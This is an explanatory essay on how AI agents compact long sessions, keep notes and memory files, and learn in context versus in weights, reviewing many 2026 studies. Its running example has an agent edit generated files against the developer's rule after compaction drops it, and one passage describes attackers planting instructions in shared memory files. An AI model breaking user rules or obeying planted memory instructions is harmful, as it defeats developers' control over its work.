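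Models can also learn to compact better. *CompactionRL* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air jointly on doing tasks and writing its own summaries. On tasks long enough to trigger compaction, the resulting model did better than versions trained without compaction or without the training on summaries. Much of the loss in the experiments above may therefore come from using models and prompts that were never adapted to compaction.

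The broadest evidence comes from METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do. In November 2026, it reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The hours refer to how long a human expert would take, as a METR researcher explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A model with a 27-hour horizon completes tasks of that length about half the time. The model may need far less time, and some of these tasks may fit into a single million-token window. The result therefore shows that agents can finish long tasks, but not how many compactions they can go through and still finish.

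The harm from compaction also depends on the kind of task. In a January update, METR (2026) described its earlier tasks as a test of skills for research and software engineering. Such work leaves much of its progress in files, where compaction does the least harm, and an agent can often run a test to check for mistakes. But tests won't usually reveal that the agent broke a rule along the way. In the earlier debugging example, the agent could edit a generated file against the developer's instructions and pass every test, but the next build would erase the fix.

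## Methods that lose less when a session is compacted

In ordinary compaction, a model summarizes the history when the context window is nearly full, and nothing checks the summary. Researchers have tried deleting text instead of summarizing it, compacting at a better moment, checking the summary, training models to compact, and keeping the original text available.

### Deleting text without rewriting it

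A model that summarises in its own words can misstate what happened. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, avoid this with a method that only removes or shortens text and needs no call to a model. When the context reaches a set length, the harness does the following:

1. It keeps the system prompt, the user's first message and the latest turns word for word.
2. It cuts each older piece of the agent's reasoning to 300 characters.
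3. It reduces each older tool call to a short signature, such as the tool's name and the file's path.
4. It keeps older tool results of up to 500 characters and drops longer ones.
5. It discards the block of text left by the previous compaction.

The agent can repeat a call from its signature if it needs the result again. Tool calls and results took up 84% of the context when the team ran GLM 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, so much of the context can be deleted.

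An ordinary summary builds on the previous one, but CliffCompaction compacts only the work done since the last compaction. No text is compacted twice, so errors can't build up from one summary to the next. However, no direct trace of a turn remains after two compactions unless the agent has repeated it since.

In the debugging session, the rule against editing generated files would survive because it is in the first message, but a rule the developer added an hour later would be lost. According to the paper, the method preserves user directives for two compaction windows, but the pseudocode has no step that copies later user messages, so the later rule might disappear sooner than that.

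With a compaction threshold of 16K tokens, GLM 5.1's average cost per Terminal-Bench task fell from $0.55 to $0.27, and its success rate rose from 49.8% to 54.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source projects, compaction saved only 7% to 19% with a simple harness and a 32K threshold. The savings also depend on the price of cached input, which for GLM 5.1 is just under a fifth of the ordinary price. If it were a fortieth, as with Claude Fable 5.2, the same Terminal-Bench tokens would cost about $0.18 without compaction and $0.19 with it.

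When compaction saves money, the savings can pay for more attempts. With Kimi K2.6, three attempts at every Terminal-Bench task cost $58 with compaction and $92 without. A small program that chose among the three attempts scored 69.7% with compaction and 64.0% without.

The next table compares four methods, all tested with Kimi K2.7. On KernelBench, an agent has up to 400 steps to make GPU programs run faster. A sliding window keeps only the latest turns that fit in the context window.

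| Method | SWE-bench Verified, solved | KernelBench, speed-up | KernelBench, cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 72.8% | 2.86× | $21.52 |
| Summarising | 70.3% | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Clearing old results, then summarising | 71.0% | 3.33× | $12.84 |
| CliffCompaction | 71.3% | 3.58× | $8.32 |

Summarising nearly matched CliffCompaction on KernelBench. Without compaction, the typical run filled its 256K window after about 99 steps, and the average speed-up was 1.30×. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the run continue. The sliding window was expensive because it changes the beginning of the history at almost every step, which makes the cache useless.

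CliffCompaction had a clearer lead in Claude Code. With GLM 5.3 Flash and contexts that peaked at about 45K tokens, it solved 76.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 71.0% for Claude Code's own summarising.

How often agents reread files may help explain why deletion works. On SWE-bench Verified, agents reread files about 5.0 more times per task with CliffCompaction than with the full history, but only 2.4 more times with summaries. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an agent notices an obvious gap in its history and goes back to the file, but is less likely to check when it has a plausible paraphrase. Rereading helps with files but not with the user's remarks in conversation.

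*The Complexity Trap* (2025), from the software company JetBrains, had already questioned whether coding agents need summaries. It tested observation masking, which hides old tool results and keeps the rest of the history. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, masking solved 54.8% of tasks and summarising solved 53.8%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 35.6% and 36.0%. Masking was consistently the cheapest option, and the extra calls for summaries improved the results little or not at all.

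Both methods decide what to delete by age and length. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a scheme called Context Window Lifecycle that uses the structure of the work instead. The agent marks the start and end of each episode, labels it as exploration or action, and lists the explorations each action relied on. When the context exceeds its limit, a fixed program removes the oldest finished action first, because its effects are already saved in files. The program removes an exploration only after it has removed every action that relied on it. Within an episode, it removes long search results before file contents and shorter command output, and deletes the whole episode only as a last resort. It never removes anything the user wrote.

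This protects a user's rule at any point in the session, but the program may delete an exploration too early if the agent relied on it without naming it. Near the limit, the program may also delete something at almost every turn, which keeps invalidating the cache. Semenov and Dorofeev report one session that completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions, though an agent working through separate tasks can safely forget the finished ones.

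### Choosing the moment

A token threshold can interrupt an agent halfway through a calculation or just before it saves a fix. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, let the model judge whether the moment is right:

1. At regular intervals, the harness adds a short list of conditions to the context and asks the model whether to compact.
2. The model checks the conditions and quotes evidence from its own work. It should compact when it has finished a subtask or is converging on an answer, and carry on when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck.
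3. If the answer is yes, the same model writes a summary that replaces the history.
4. If the answer is no, the harness removes the question and the work continues.

The question comes at the end of the context, so the model can reuse its cache and the check takes very little extra compute. The list of conditions matters because models given only a compaction tool used it at unhelpful moments or hardly at all.

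In one search task, the answer, "Medusa mushroom", depended on four facts. Compacting at fixed intervals erased facts the agent had already verified, and it guessed "Morel Mushroom". When allowed to choose when to compact, the agent wrote each summary just after verifying a fact and found the right answer.

On competition mathematics, with similar token budgets, letting the model choose when to compact worked better than compacting at fixed intervals in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, with average gains per model between 1.5 and 7.2 points. On web search, it scored 5 to 9 points higher than running without compaction, at 30% to 70% lower cost.

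Better timing could help even more. With Qwen3-4B on one set of problems, summaries at fixed intervals turned 1,486 wrong answers into right ones but also 1,009 right answers into wrong ones. If the harness had skipped every summary when the current answer was right, accuracy would have been 52.9% instead of 41.4%. A real harness has no answer key to do this with. When the model chose when to summarize, accuracy was 45.5%.

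The method should suit cases like the SymPy bug, where an agent had found the fix but not yet written it to a file. But Li and colleagues tested it on mathematics and search, not coding, and even a well-timed summary can leave out a rule.

### Checking a summary before using it

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks a summary against what the agent does next. While one model call writes the summary, the agent keeps working from the full history. Another model call, the judge, then checks whether the summary supports the same plan as those new steps and contains the facts the agent used in them. If so, the harness adopts the summary and appends the new steps. If not, it first corrects the summary using the judge's diagnosis.

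A judge can check a summary by comparing it with what the agent does next when it still has the full history. An agent that already works from the summary can't provide this check, because its actions will agree with any mistake in it. In one coding task, the user wanted calls to a function removed from a.py but kept in b.py. The summary included an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code by following it. With the full history, the agent would have left b.py alone and started testing, and a judge could have compared those actions with the summary.

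An agent can take a few steps in the time it takes to write a summary, on average 2.1 in web search and 3.7 in coding. Most of the errors that Chen and colleagues traced appeared within that many steps. In web search, 97% appeared in the first step after compaction, while in coding 60% appeared in the first step and 88% within three. Slipstream raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary summarising. It also cut total time by up to 39.7%, partly because the agent keeps working while the summary is written.

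The short window is a serious weakness when a summary needs to preserve prohibitions. If the agent is fixing documentation when the harness compacts the session, nothing in its next three steps depends on the rule about generated files. The judge can therefore accept a summary that omits the rule, and the agent may break the rule 200 steps later.

Source-judged compaction, by contrast, checks the summary against the session's history. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) noticed that summarising prompts call for next steps as well as facts, and that an agent can't tell afterwards which entries the summariser inferred. In 667 summaries produced with OpenClaw's prompt on AppWorld, at most 3.4% of the exact identifiers lacked a source in the apps' output or the previous summary, compared with 67.7% of the open tasks and 86.1% of the pending user requests.

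Summary entries without a source can do damage, though a plan can be sensible without one. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry, and only 4 of those entries had support in the apps' output. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

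To remove unsupported entries from a new summary, the harness splits the summary into entries and retrieves relevant passages from the history. A judge model then estimates the probability that each entry has a source, and the harness deletes the entries that score too low. The harness has to repeat this at every compaction because each new summary contains about four unsupported plans or decisions. With this method, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and benchmark.

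Deletion can't restore anything the summariser left out, though, and omissions caused about 90% of the failures in the Slipstream study. The two studies may disagree because omissions are easy for an agent to repair in AppWorld, while a false instruction looks like part of its task. The judge accepts only the environment's output and the previous summary as sources. In a real conversation, the harness would also have to count later user messages, or the judge might delete a rule the user had just added.

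### Training a model to compact

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. For coding, a program can test the result and give a reward of 1 or 0. Compaction divides each attempt into stretches of work with summaries between them. *CompactionRL* applies the attempt's final reward to every stretch and every summary, so a summary is rewarded when later work succeeds.

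Summaries affect success. With GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent, changing only the summarising model moved the SWE-bench Verified score between 49.0% and 55.5%. But it is hard to tell how much any one summary contributed to an outcome. If an agent writes a good summary at step 100 and then ruins the project with a careless edit at step 180, the attempt fails and the low reward counts against the summary too. A summary that lost the rule about generated files may still be rewarded when an attempt succeeds, because no test checked the rule. It takes many attempts to average out accidents like the careless edit, and no number of attempts corrects for a loss that the reward doesn't measure.

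The method reduces the problem in three ways:

- A second model, the critic, estimates the chance of success as the attempt proceeds. Training then credits each token according to how the outcome compares with that estimate.
- Every token has the same weight, so an attempt with many compactions doesn't count for more than one with few.
- Credit shrinks with distance from the end. If the model writes *n* tokens in later segments, training multiplies a segment's credit by (γλ)ⁿ, where γλ is a number close to 1. With γλ = 0.9999 and 10,000 later tokens, the factor is 0.37.

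Without the distance correction, training would treat every summary as if the final result came immediately after it. For GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified, removing the equal weighting lowered the score by 6.4 points, and removing the distance correction lowered it by 3.4. Leaving the summaries out of training lowered the score by only 1.9 points on that benchmark but by 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. The model's summaries also became longer and more detailed during training. The developers of GLM-5.2 have since used the method to train it.

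Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal. A good summary should lead the agent to act as it would have acted with the full history. After each compaction, the agent works from its summary, and the training program calculates the probability of every possible next token twice, once given the summary and once given the history before compaction. The summary's penalty is

*D* = Σ KL(*p*_summary ‖ *p*_history)

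where KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. The sum runs over the tokens that the agent writes before the next compaction or the end of the task.

The later actions get a signal too. Each token receives a credit of ln(*p*_history/*p*_summary), which is negative if the token was more likely with the summary than with the history. Suppose the history contains a rule against editing generated files, and the model has a 60% probability of starting such an edit with the summary but 1% with the history. The credit is ln(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1, so training discourages the edit even if the task succeeds. This also addresses the lost-rule problem, but only when the model has occasion to break the rule before the next compaction.

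The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a 32K context limit. It scored 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a web-search test, compared with 58.2% when training used only the task reward. A version with a 128K window and no compaction scored one point higher on that test and 4.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified.

Using only the penalty on summaries lowered the search score by 1.5 points, while using only the signal for later actions raised it by 2.1. Using both raised it by 4.6, so part of the benefit comes from teaching the agent to work from a summary, not just from better summaries. A developer who can't change the model's weights can't use either training method.

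### Keeping the full history within reach

A harness can avoid much of the guessing if it keeps the original history and brings parts of it back when the agent needs them. Chai and colleagues' KVMEM system does this with the stored keys and values. It divides the history into blocks of 32 tokens and represents each block by its average key. At each agent step, it compares the current input with these averages and loads the blocks that match best. It always keeps the beginning of the history and the latest blocks.

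The table shows how often a Qwen model succeeded with different forms of memory. LongMemEval-S has questions about past conversations of roughly 115,000 tokens, while the AgentLongBench tasks here have histories of a million tokens.

| Memory | LongMemEval-S | AgentLongBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 86.6% | too long for the model |
| Summary only | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| Summary and text search | 86.2% | 42.0% |
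| KVMEM | 85.6% | 50.0% |

On the shorter histories, ordinary text search recovers almost everything that the summary lost, so the advantage comes from keeping the original in any searchable form. KVMEM's main benefit there is speed, because the model doesn't have to reread the recovered passages. With a million tokens of history, KVMEM was ready to answer in 0.73 seconds, while text search took 39 seconds, not counting the time to write the summary.

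The system can still miss a block, especially when a short rule shares its block with unrelated text. It also needs about 34 GB of disk space for a million tokens. Because it requires control over the server that runs the model, it can't work through a provider's ordinary interface.

Recursive language models, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed in 2025, keep the history as data in a programming environment. The model writes code to search and divide the history, then calls itself or another model on selected pieces. Only the results enter the main context. This method suits exact lookups, such as the web-address test. For a vague question, the model has to decide where to look, and many calls can make the answer slow and expensive.

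Subagents keep detail out of the main context from the start. The main agent hands over a task, the subagent does the reading and testing in its own context, and only its report comes back. Semenov and Dorofeev describe context folding, which gives a single agent a similar ability through two actions. "Branch" opens a separate context for a subtask, and "return" closes it and leaves only a short message. The main history stayed near 8,000 tokens while the agent processed more than 100,000. The developers trained the agent with penalties for letting the main history grow too long, straying from the subtask and making failed tool calls.

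A subagent's report is also a summary, but it is easier to write because the subagent is given the question in advance. A subagent that investigates the unreliable test can report the leftover temporary file and omit the dozen test runs. It may also omit a security flaw it found, because the flaw wasn't part of the question. The main agent has to pass on the user's rules, since a subagent with a separate context doesn't otherwise have them.

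### How the gains compare

Five of the methods have a direct comparison with a model that wrote ordinary summaries.

| Method | Model | Test | Ordinary summaries | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliffCompaction | Kimi K2.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55.5% | 61.4% |
| Self-compaction | Qwen3-4B | IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 41.4% | 45.5% |
| CompactionRL | GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | 62.5% | 66.4% |
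| RECAP | Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| KVMEM | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSWE (long coding tasks) | 43.8% | 48.4% |

The two training methods were compared with models that also had reinforcement learning, so their gains in the table exclude the general benefit of training. The gains in the table are between about 4 and 6 points, similar to the smaller of the compaction losses that Min and colleagues measured. They come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some are also uncertain. KVMEM's lead on DeepSWE is 31 successes against 28 in 64 attempts, which could easily be chance. Most of the models are small or mid-sized, and stronger ones may have less to gain because they already write better summaries.

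A harness could combine several of these methods, for example by waiting until a subtask is finished before compacting and then checking the summary, but it would still have to predict what will matter later. CliffCompaction relies on the agent being able to get long results back. Slipstream relies on the next few steps being typical of later ones, and a trained summariser relies on new tasks resembling those in its training.

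A harness can keep all of the user's instructions word for word, as Context Window Lifecycle does, instead of guessing which ones to keep. This would take little space in most sessions. The system prompt and task description made up only 2.4% of the context in the Terminal-Bench runs with GLM 5.1, and most instructions that users add later are short too. The benchmarks in the table don't measure this benefit, because they score finished tasks and not whether the agent obeyed a rule that the user added halfway through.

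## Notes and memory files that outlast a session

A new session starts with an empty history, even if the harness kept every user instruction word for word in the last one. Anything the agent should still know has to be stored outside the context, and the harness or the agent has to load it again.

### Where agents keep lessons

Developers write the simplest memory files by hand. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, and Codex and many other agents load AGENTS.md. More than 60,000 open-source projects include such a file. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), these files record things like a project's architecture, test commands and coding conventions. One bioinformatics library's file has only 21 lines, which cover running commands, code style and folder layout.

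The same file can have different effects in different agents, because harnesses load these files differently. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes several approaches. Codex joins all the AGENTS.md files from the project's top folder down to the current one, so a more specific rule takes precedence only by coming later in the text. OpenCode looks for AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and CONTEXT.md and uses the first name it finds, so if a project splits its rules between two of them, the agent may receive only some of the rules. OpenCode adds a subfolder's rules only once the agent reads a file there, which saves room in the context.

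Agents can also write notes for themselves. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which agents keep notes between sessions and share them with one another. i-SCOOP explains that the notes are ordinary files in a folder, which the agent reads and edits with the tools it uses for any other file.

An agent needs a way to search its notes when there are too many to load. Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to their agents, extracts short statements from each step of the work and later retrieves the ones that seem most relevant to the current step.

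### Four steps from a discovery to its use

In the earlier debugging session, the agent worked out that one test fails intermittently because another test leaves a temporary file behind. Suppose the agent runs into the same failure in a new session a month later. The discovery helps only if the agent wrote it down, finds the note and applies it correctly.

An agent can easily miss a lesson, because if the test passes on the second try, it may carry on without looking for a cause. It also needs a way to check its explanation, in this case by running the two tests in both orders. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, measured what happens without such feedback. DeepSeek-V3.1 had to label figures in financial reports with one of 139 types, and it got 70.7% right without notes. It got 76.7% right when it saw the correct answer after each attempt and updated its notes,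 but only 67.3% when it updated them without seeing the answers. A wrong label produces no error message, so little stopped the model from recording its mistakes as lessons.

Writing a useful note is hard because the writer still has the whole session in its context, while the reader will have only the note. Suppose an export test fails only when it runs after another test that leaves a file behind. "The export test is flaky" is short and true, but it could lead a later agent to ignore a real failure. A useful note names both tests, the leftover file and the order that triggers the problem.

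A search for "export test fails" would probably find that note. But the same leftover file might break an import test, and a search for that error could miss a note about exports. Anthropic points out that file names, folders and timestamps can guide an agent to the right information, although looking it up is slower than having it ready. The rule against editing generated files is harder to retrieve, because an agent that doesn't know the rule has no reason to search for it. Prohibitions therefore belong in a file that the harness always loads.

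An agent can find a lesson and still misapply it. In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a date-parsing bug that appeared four times in an app built with Claude. The right fix had gone into only one of two pollers (programs that regularly check for new data), and nobody had checked the other. An agent can also apply a lesson too widely. If the export function really breaks, the agent might dismiss the failure because of the note about the unreliable test.

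### How rewriting can ruin a set of notes

An agent that keeps updating its notes can also lose most of their contents in a single rewrite. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, has the model rewrite all its notes after each task. Zhang and colleagues followed one such run on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without any notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. It is like a bad compaction, except that the damage carries over into every later task.

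Their own method, ACE, never asks a model to rewrite everything:

1. The model attempts a task and marks which of its existing notes helped or misled it.
2. A second call to the model examines the attempt and extracts lessons.
3. A third call turns the lessons into a few separate entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or done harm.
4. An ordinary program adds the entries to the notes and removes near-duplicates.

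A bad update can then spoil a few entries but can't erase the rest. Notes from AppWorld's training tasks raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on a separate set of tasks from 42.4% to 57.2%, even though the only feedback during note-taking was whether the model's code and actions had worked. Filling the context with worked examples from the training tasks raised the score only to 46.0%.

### Whether instruction files help coding agents

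*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), the first large test of AGENTS.md and similar instruction files, found little benefit. Four coding agents attempted 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had included such files. The agents worked without a file or with a model-generated one, and on the 138 tasks also with the developers' own. Hidden tests checked whether each solution was correct.

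Compared with working without a file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the well-known projects and by 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. But generated files raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. The files are short (the developers' averaged 641 words), so most of the extra cost probably came from the extra work they led to. On the lesser-known projects, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 46.5 steps per task with a generated file and 40.7 without one.

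With the files, the agents ran more tests, searched more of the project and used the tools that the files recommended. Most of the files included an overview of the project, but the overviews did not help the agents reach the relevant code any sooner. An agent can list the folders itself, so an overview adds little that it couldn't quickly find out.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller experiment with newer models and also tested notes that the agent had to look up. Each agent attempted every task three times under each condition.

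| Condition | Claude Code, solved | Codex, solved |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| File always in the context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes looked up when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The study used 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, so it would probably miss a difference of a few points. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference.

One project's file did save time. It warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which the agent could not otherwise have known until it had run the tests. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt, compared with 2.44 times when the file was always in the context and 1.67 when it could look up the notes. The average attempt took about 34 minutes with either form of notes and 45 without. The result rests on five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

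Both studies measure success by whether the code passes tests, so they provide little evidence about rules that tests don't check. The rule against editing generated files could be the most valuable line in a project's CLAUDE.md without changing the success rate. The results are a good reason to leave out anything the agent can find in the code, but not to leave out prohibitions.

### Notes compared with the full history

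*Continual Learning Bench* measures what agents learn from the work itself, rather than from an instruction file written beforehand. In one part, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Its names and conventions are confusing; for example, it stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of them it leaves unused. Once it has learned how the database stores prices, it can answer later questions with fewer queries.

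The benchmark runs each system twice, once with its experience carried forward and once with a fresh start for every question. It then calculates

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If the reward is 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%. The next table shows the average gain across the benchmark's six fields, with the average cost of a run in brackets.

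| What carries experience forward | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 25.4% ($30.40) | 20.1% ($18.40) |
| Claude Code or Codex, with compaction | 23.9% ($38.60) | 14.6% ($27.20) |
| A notepad that the model keeps | 18.2% ($31.50) | 7.8% ($14.30) |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% ($18.30) |
| ACE | – | 8.6% ($62.80) |

The full history clearly beat the notepad with both models. The paper's broader conclusion, that keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems, is a little too strong, because Mem0 matched the full history on gain and the difference in their rewards was within the margin of error. The notepad's one advantage was that, with Sonnet 4.6, it carried knowledge over better than any other system when the conditions of a task changed, although it adapted more slowly afterwards.

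ACE did well on AppWorld but poorly on *Continual Learning Bench*. On AppWorld it was compared with worked examples given to an older model, while *Continual Learning Bench* compares it with the system's own full history given to newer models. ACE could also go over the AppWorld training tasks up to five times, whereas *Continual Learning Bench* allows one pass through a series of tasks, usually a few dozen. Notes may need more experience than that before they are worth writing.

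*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of written notes from that of the history. Agents worked through 100 tasks in a fixed order in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. After each task they received feedback and could write or revise "skills", files of reusable instructions. In three of the fields, two of the models were also tested with the same history and feedback but could not write skills. The average score was 0.469 when every task started fresh, 0.585 with the history alone and 0.582 with the history and skills.

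So the skills added nothing on average, but the agents that wrote them still had their earlier work in the context, which is when notes are least needed. A developer who starts a new session every morning can't keep months of history in the context, so the useful comparison for them is between notes and no notes. ACE's AppWorld result is closer to that situation.

### What a stronger model gets from its notes

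When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to files that persist between attempts at the card game Slay the Spire improved the model's performance "three times more than for Opus 4.8". This figure compares how much the files helped each model. For example, if they raised Opus 4.8's score by 4 points, they raised Fable 5's by 12, whatever score each model started from. Anthropic didn't publish the scores, so the benefit could be large or small. Anthropic also says that Fable 5 reached the game's final act three times more often, but this is a separate result and may be due more to better play than to better notes.

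In a second test, Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic, used the database task from *Continual Learning Bench* but ran every question in a separate session, so that only the notes carried over. According to Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn't Enough*, Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded failures and guesses, such as "maybe prc instead of prc_usd?", and rarely used them again. Opus 4.7 built up a reference document and marked what it was unsure of, but it verified only 7% to 33% of its answers. Fable 5 investigated its errors, checked its explanations, turned them into general rules and used those rules on later questions. In its best run, it verified 73% of its answers, compared with a high of 33% for Opus 4.7. Snorkel AI also reports that Fable outperformed Opus and Sonnet on the benchmark.

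Neither test separates how well a model writes notes from how well it reads them. Giving Opus 4.8 the notes that Fable 5 wrote, and vice versa, could do that. Gloaguen and colleagues tried something similar with instruction files, giving two weaker models files that stronger ones had generated. Success rose by 2% on the well-known projects and fell by 3% on the others, so a stronger writer brought no clear benefit. But those files described a project before any work had begun. Notes about a mistake and its cause contain information that the reader can't get from the code, and a stronger writer may matter more there.

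### Crowded, outdated and conflicting notes

Notes take up room that the task also needs. Suppose each session adds 300 tokens of notes and a developer runs five sessions a day. After 200 working days, the notes total 300,000 tokens, which is too long for a 200,000-token window and fills 30% of a million-token one. At Claude Fable 5.2's cached-input price of $0.20 per million tokens, reading them costs $0.06 per call, or $48 over an 800-turn session. That is more than the whole session cost with compaction in the earlier example. Loading only the relevant notes avoids most of this expense but brings back the problem of finding them.

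Notes also go out of date. Halfway through the database task, a migration renames tables and changes how some values are stored. Agents often kept relying on what they had learned before the migration, even when the feedback showed that their answers were now wrong. The note about the export test would also be out of date once somebody made the other test delete its temporary file, and a later agent could then blame a new bug on a problem that no longer exists. It helps to record the date and a quick way to check the claim, such as a command that runs the two tests in the order that fails.

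If an agent adds a correction without removing the old note, the two contradict each other, and their similarity makes it harder for a model to pick out the right passage in a long context. An agent therefore needs to merge and delete notes as well as add them, which weaker models seem to do badly. In Guan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o accumulated more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, because many were tied to a single task.

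Sharing notes spreads errors along with lessons, since one agent's wrong conclusion can reach all the others. An attacker who can change a memory file can also plant instructions that every later session will load. According to *Harness Engineering*, an agent called Hermes scans each instruction file for signs of such an attack and blocks the whole file if it finds any. A false alarm would therefore block the developer's own rules.

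An agent can make some notes unnecessary by fixing the underlying problem, as with the leftover file. Similarly, a check that rejects any change to generated files protects them whether or not the rule against editing them is in the model's context.

### Facts, rules and skill

The examples that work best as notes are facts and rules, such as a slow test suite, a price in cents, or a file that nobody should edit. Each fits in a sentence, and a reader can use it without having seen how it was discovered. Skill is harder to pass on this way. Khatri looked at solutions that had failed only a few of the hidden tests, where one missing fact might have made the difference, and found that the agents had mostly lacked skill. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent built the required optimisation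 but introduced a bug. The projects' real AGENTS.md files never turned such a near miss into a success.

A developer could add "renew tokens before they expire" to the file, and the agent would probably get that task right next time. But the note wouldn't help it choose the better design in an unfamiliar case, and a note for every past mistake would soon crowd the context. Guan and colleagues found a similar divide. Written skills improved exact-answer scores in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On open-ended tasks, agents scored higher without them in five of six comparisons, though some of those differences were tiny. The researchers suggest that a written procedure can tie an agent too closely to its earlier solutions.

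Better models move this boundary because they can do more with a general hint. "Check what state the other tests leave behind" may be enough for a model that already knows how to investigate a failing test, while a weaker one would need the exact commands. The skill needed to use the hint comes from training, and the note only shows where to apply it.

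## Learning in context compared with learning in the weights

To teach a model a skill, and not just give it a hint about where to apply one, a developer can fine-tune it. The lesson then takes up no room in the context window. But training takes much longer than writing a note, a mistake is harder to undo, and the model may get worse at things it could already do.

### What each kind of learning costs

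| | In the context | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until compaction or the end of the session, unless a file brings it back | Until someone changes or replaces the weights |
| Capacity | About a million tokens, word for word | Trillions of tokens of training text, in condensed form |
| Time to add a lesson | None, since the next call can use it | Minutes to days |
| Cost per use | The model processes the text at every call | Nothing extra for the lesson itself |
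| Flexibility | The model can often reverse and combine facts | Recall often depends on how the training text put them |
| Interference | Other text can distract from the lesson | New training can damage old knowledge |
| Undoing it | Delete the text | Go back to an older copy, which also removes later lessons |

A model needs nothing in its context to use a skill stored in its weights, because the skill is already part of its calculation. A model that learned Python in training, for example, can write a loop without a manual. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 45 million times. The weights keep only a condensed version of that data, which works well for a programming language but poorly for an exact detail such as an account number.

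Whether training is worth the cost depends on how often the model needs the material. Suppose a company's manual has 200,000 tokens. With Claude Fable 5.2, rereading it from the cache costs $0.04 per call. If training the manual into the weights cost $200, the training would pay for itself after 5,000 calls. This estimate leaves out the cost of running a private version of the model. Providers keep prices down by processing many users' requests in batches with the same weights, and separate weights for each user would break up these batches, as the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out.

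A lesson in a memory file is easy to undo. If the project in the earlier example stops generating code, the developer can delete the rule against editing generated files. If the rule had been trained into the weights, removing it would take more training or an older copy of the model, because no single number in the weights corresponds to it.

### The same facts, taught both ways

A model fine-tuned on the fact that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film often can't say who directed that film, though a person who had learned the fact could. Earlier researchers named this failure the reversal curse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the results of teaching models the same facts in context and by fine-tuning.

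One training set had 3,600 examples about invented celebrities. For some of these celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test reversed that order, giving the description and checking which of four names the model assigned the highest probability. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored close to 100% with the whole training set in its context, but close to zero after fine-tuning on the same examples.

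Guessing would score 25%, so the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. The training set also included celebrities whose names sometimes came after the description, and the model apparently always chose names it had seen in that position. Part of the gap therefore comes from the wrong options in the test. The rest arises because training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" makes the description more likely after the name but doesn't make the name more likely after the description. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use attention to match the description in the question with the one in the sentence and pick up the name next to it.

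The advantage of context was smaller in a more realistic test. The team built a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other sentences in the articles pointed to the same answer. Learning in context still did better on reversals and on conclusions that combined two facts, but it hardly helped with categories that had only one fact in the articles.

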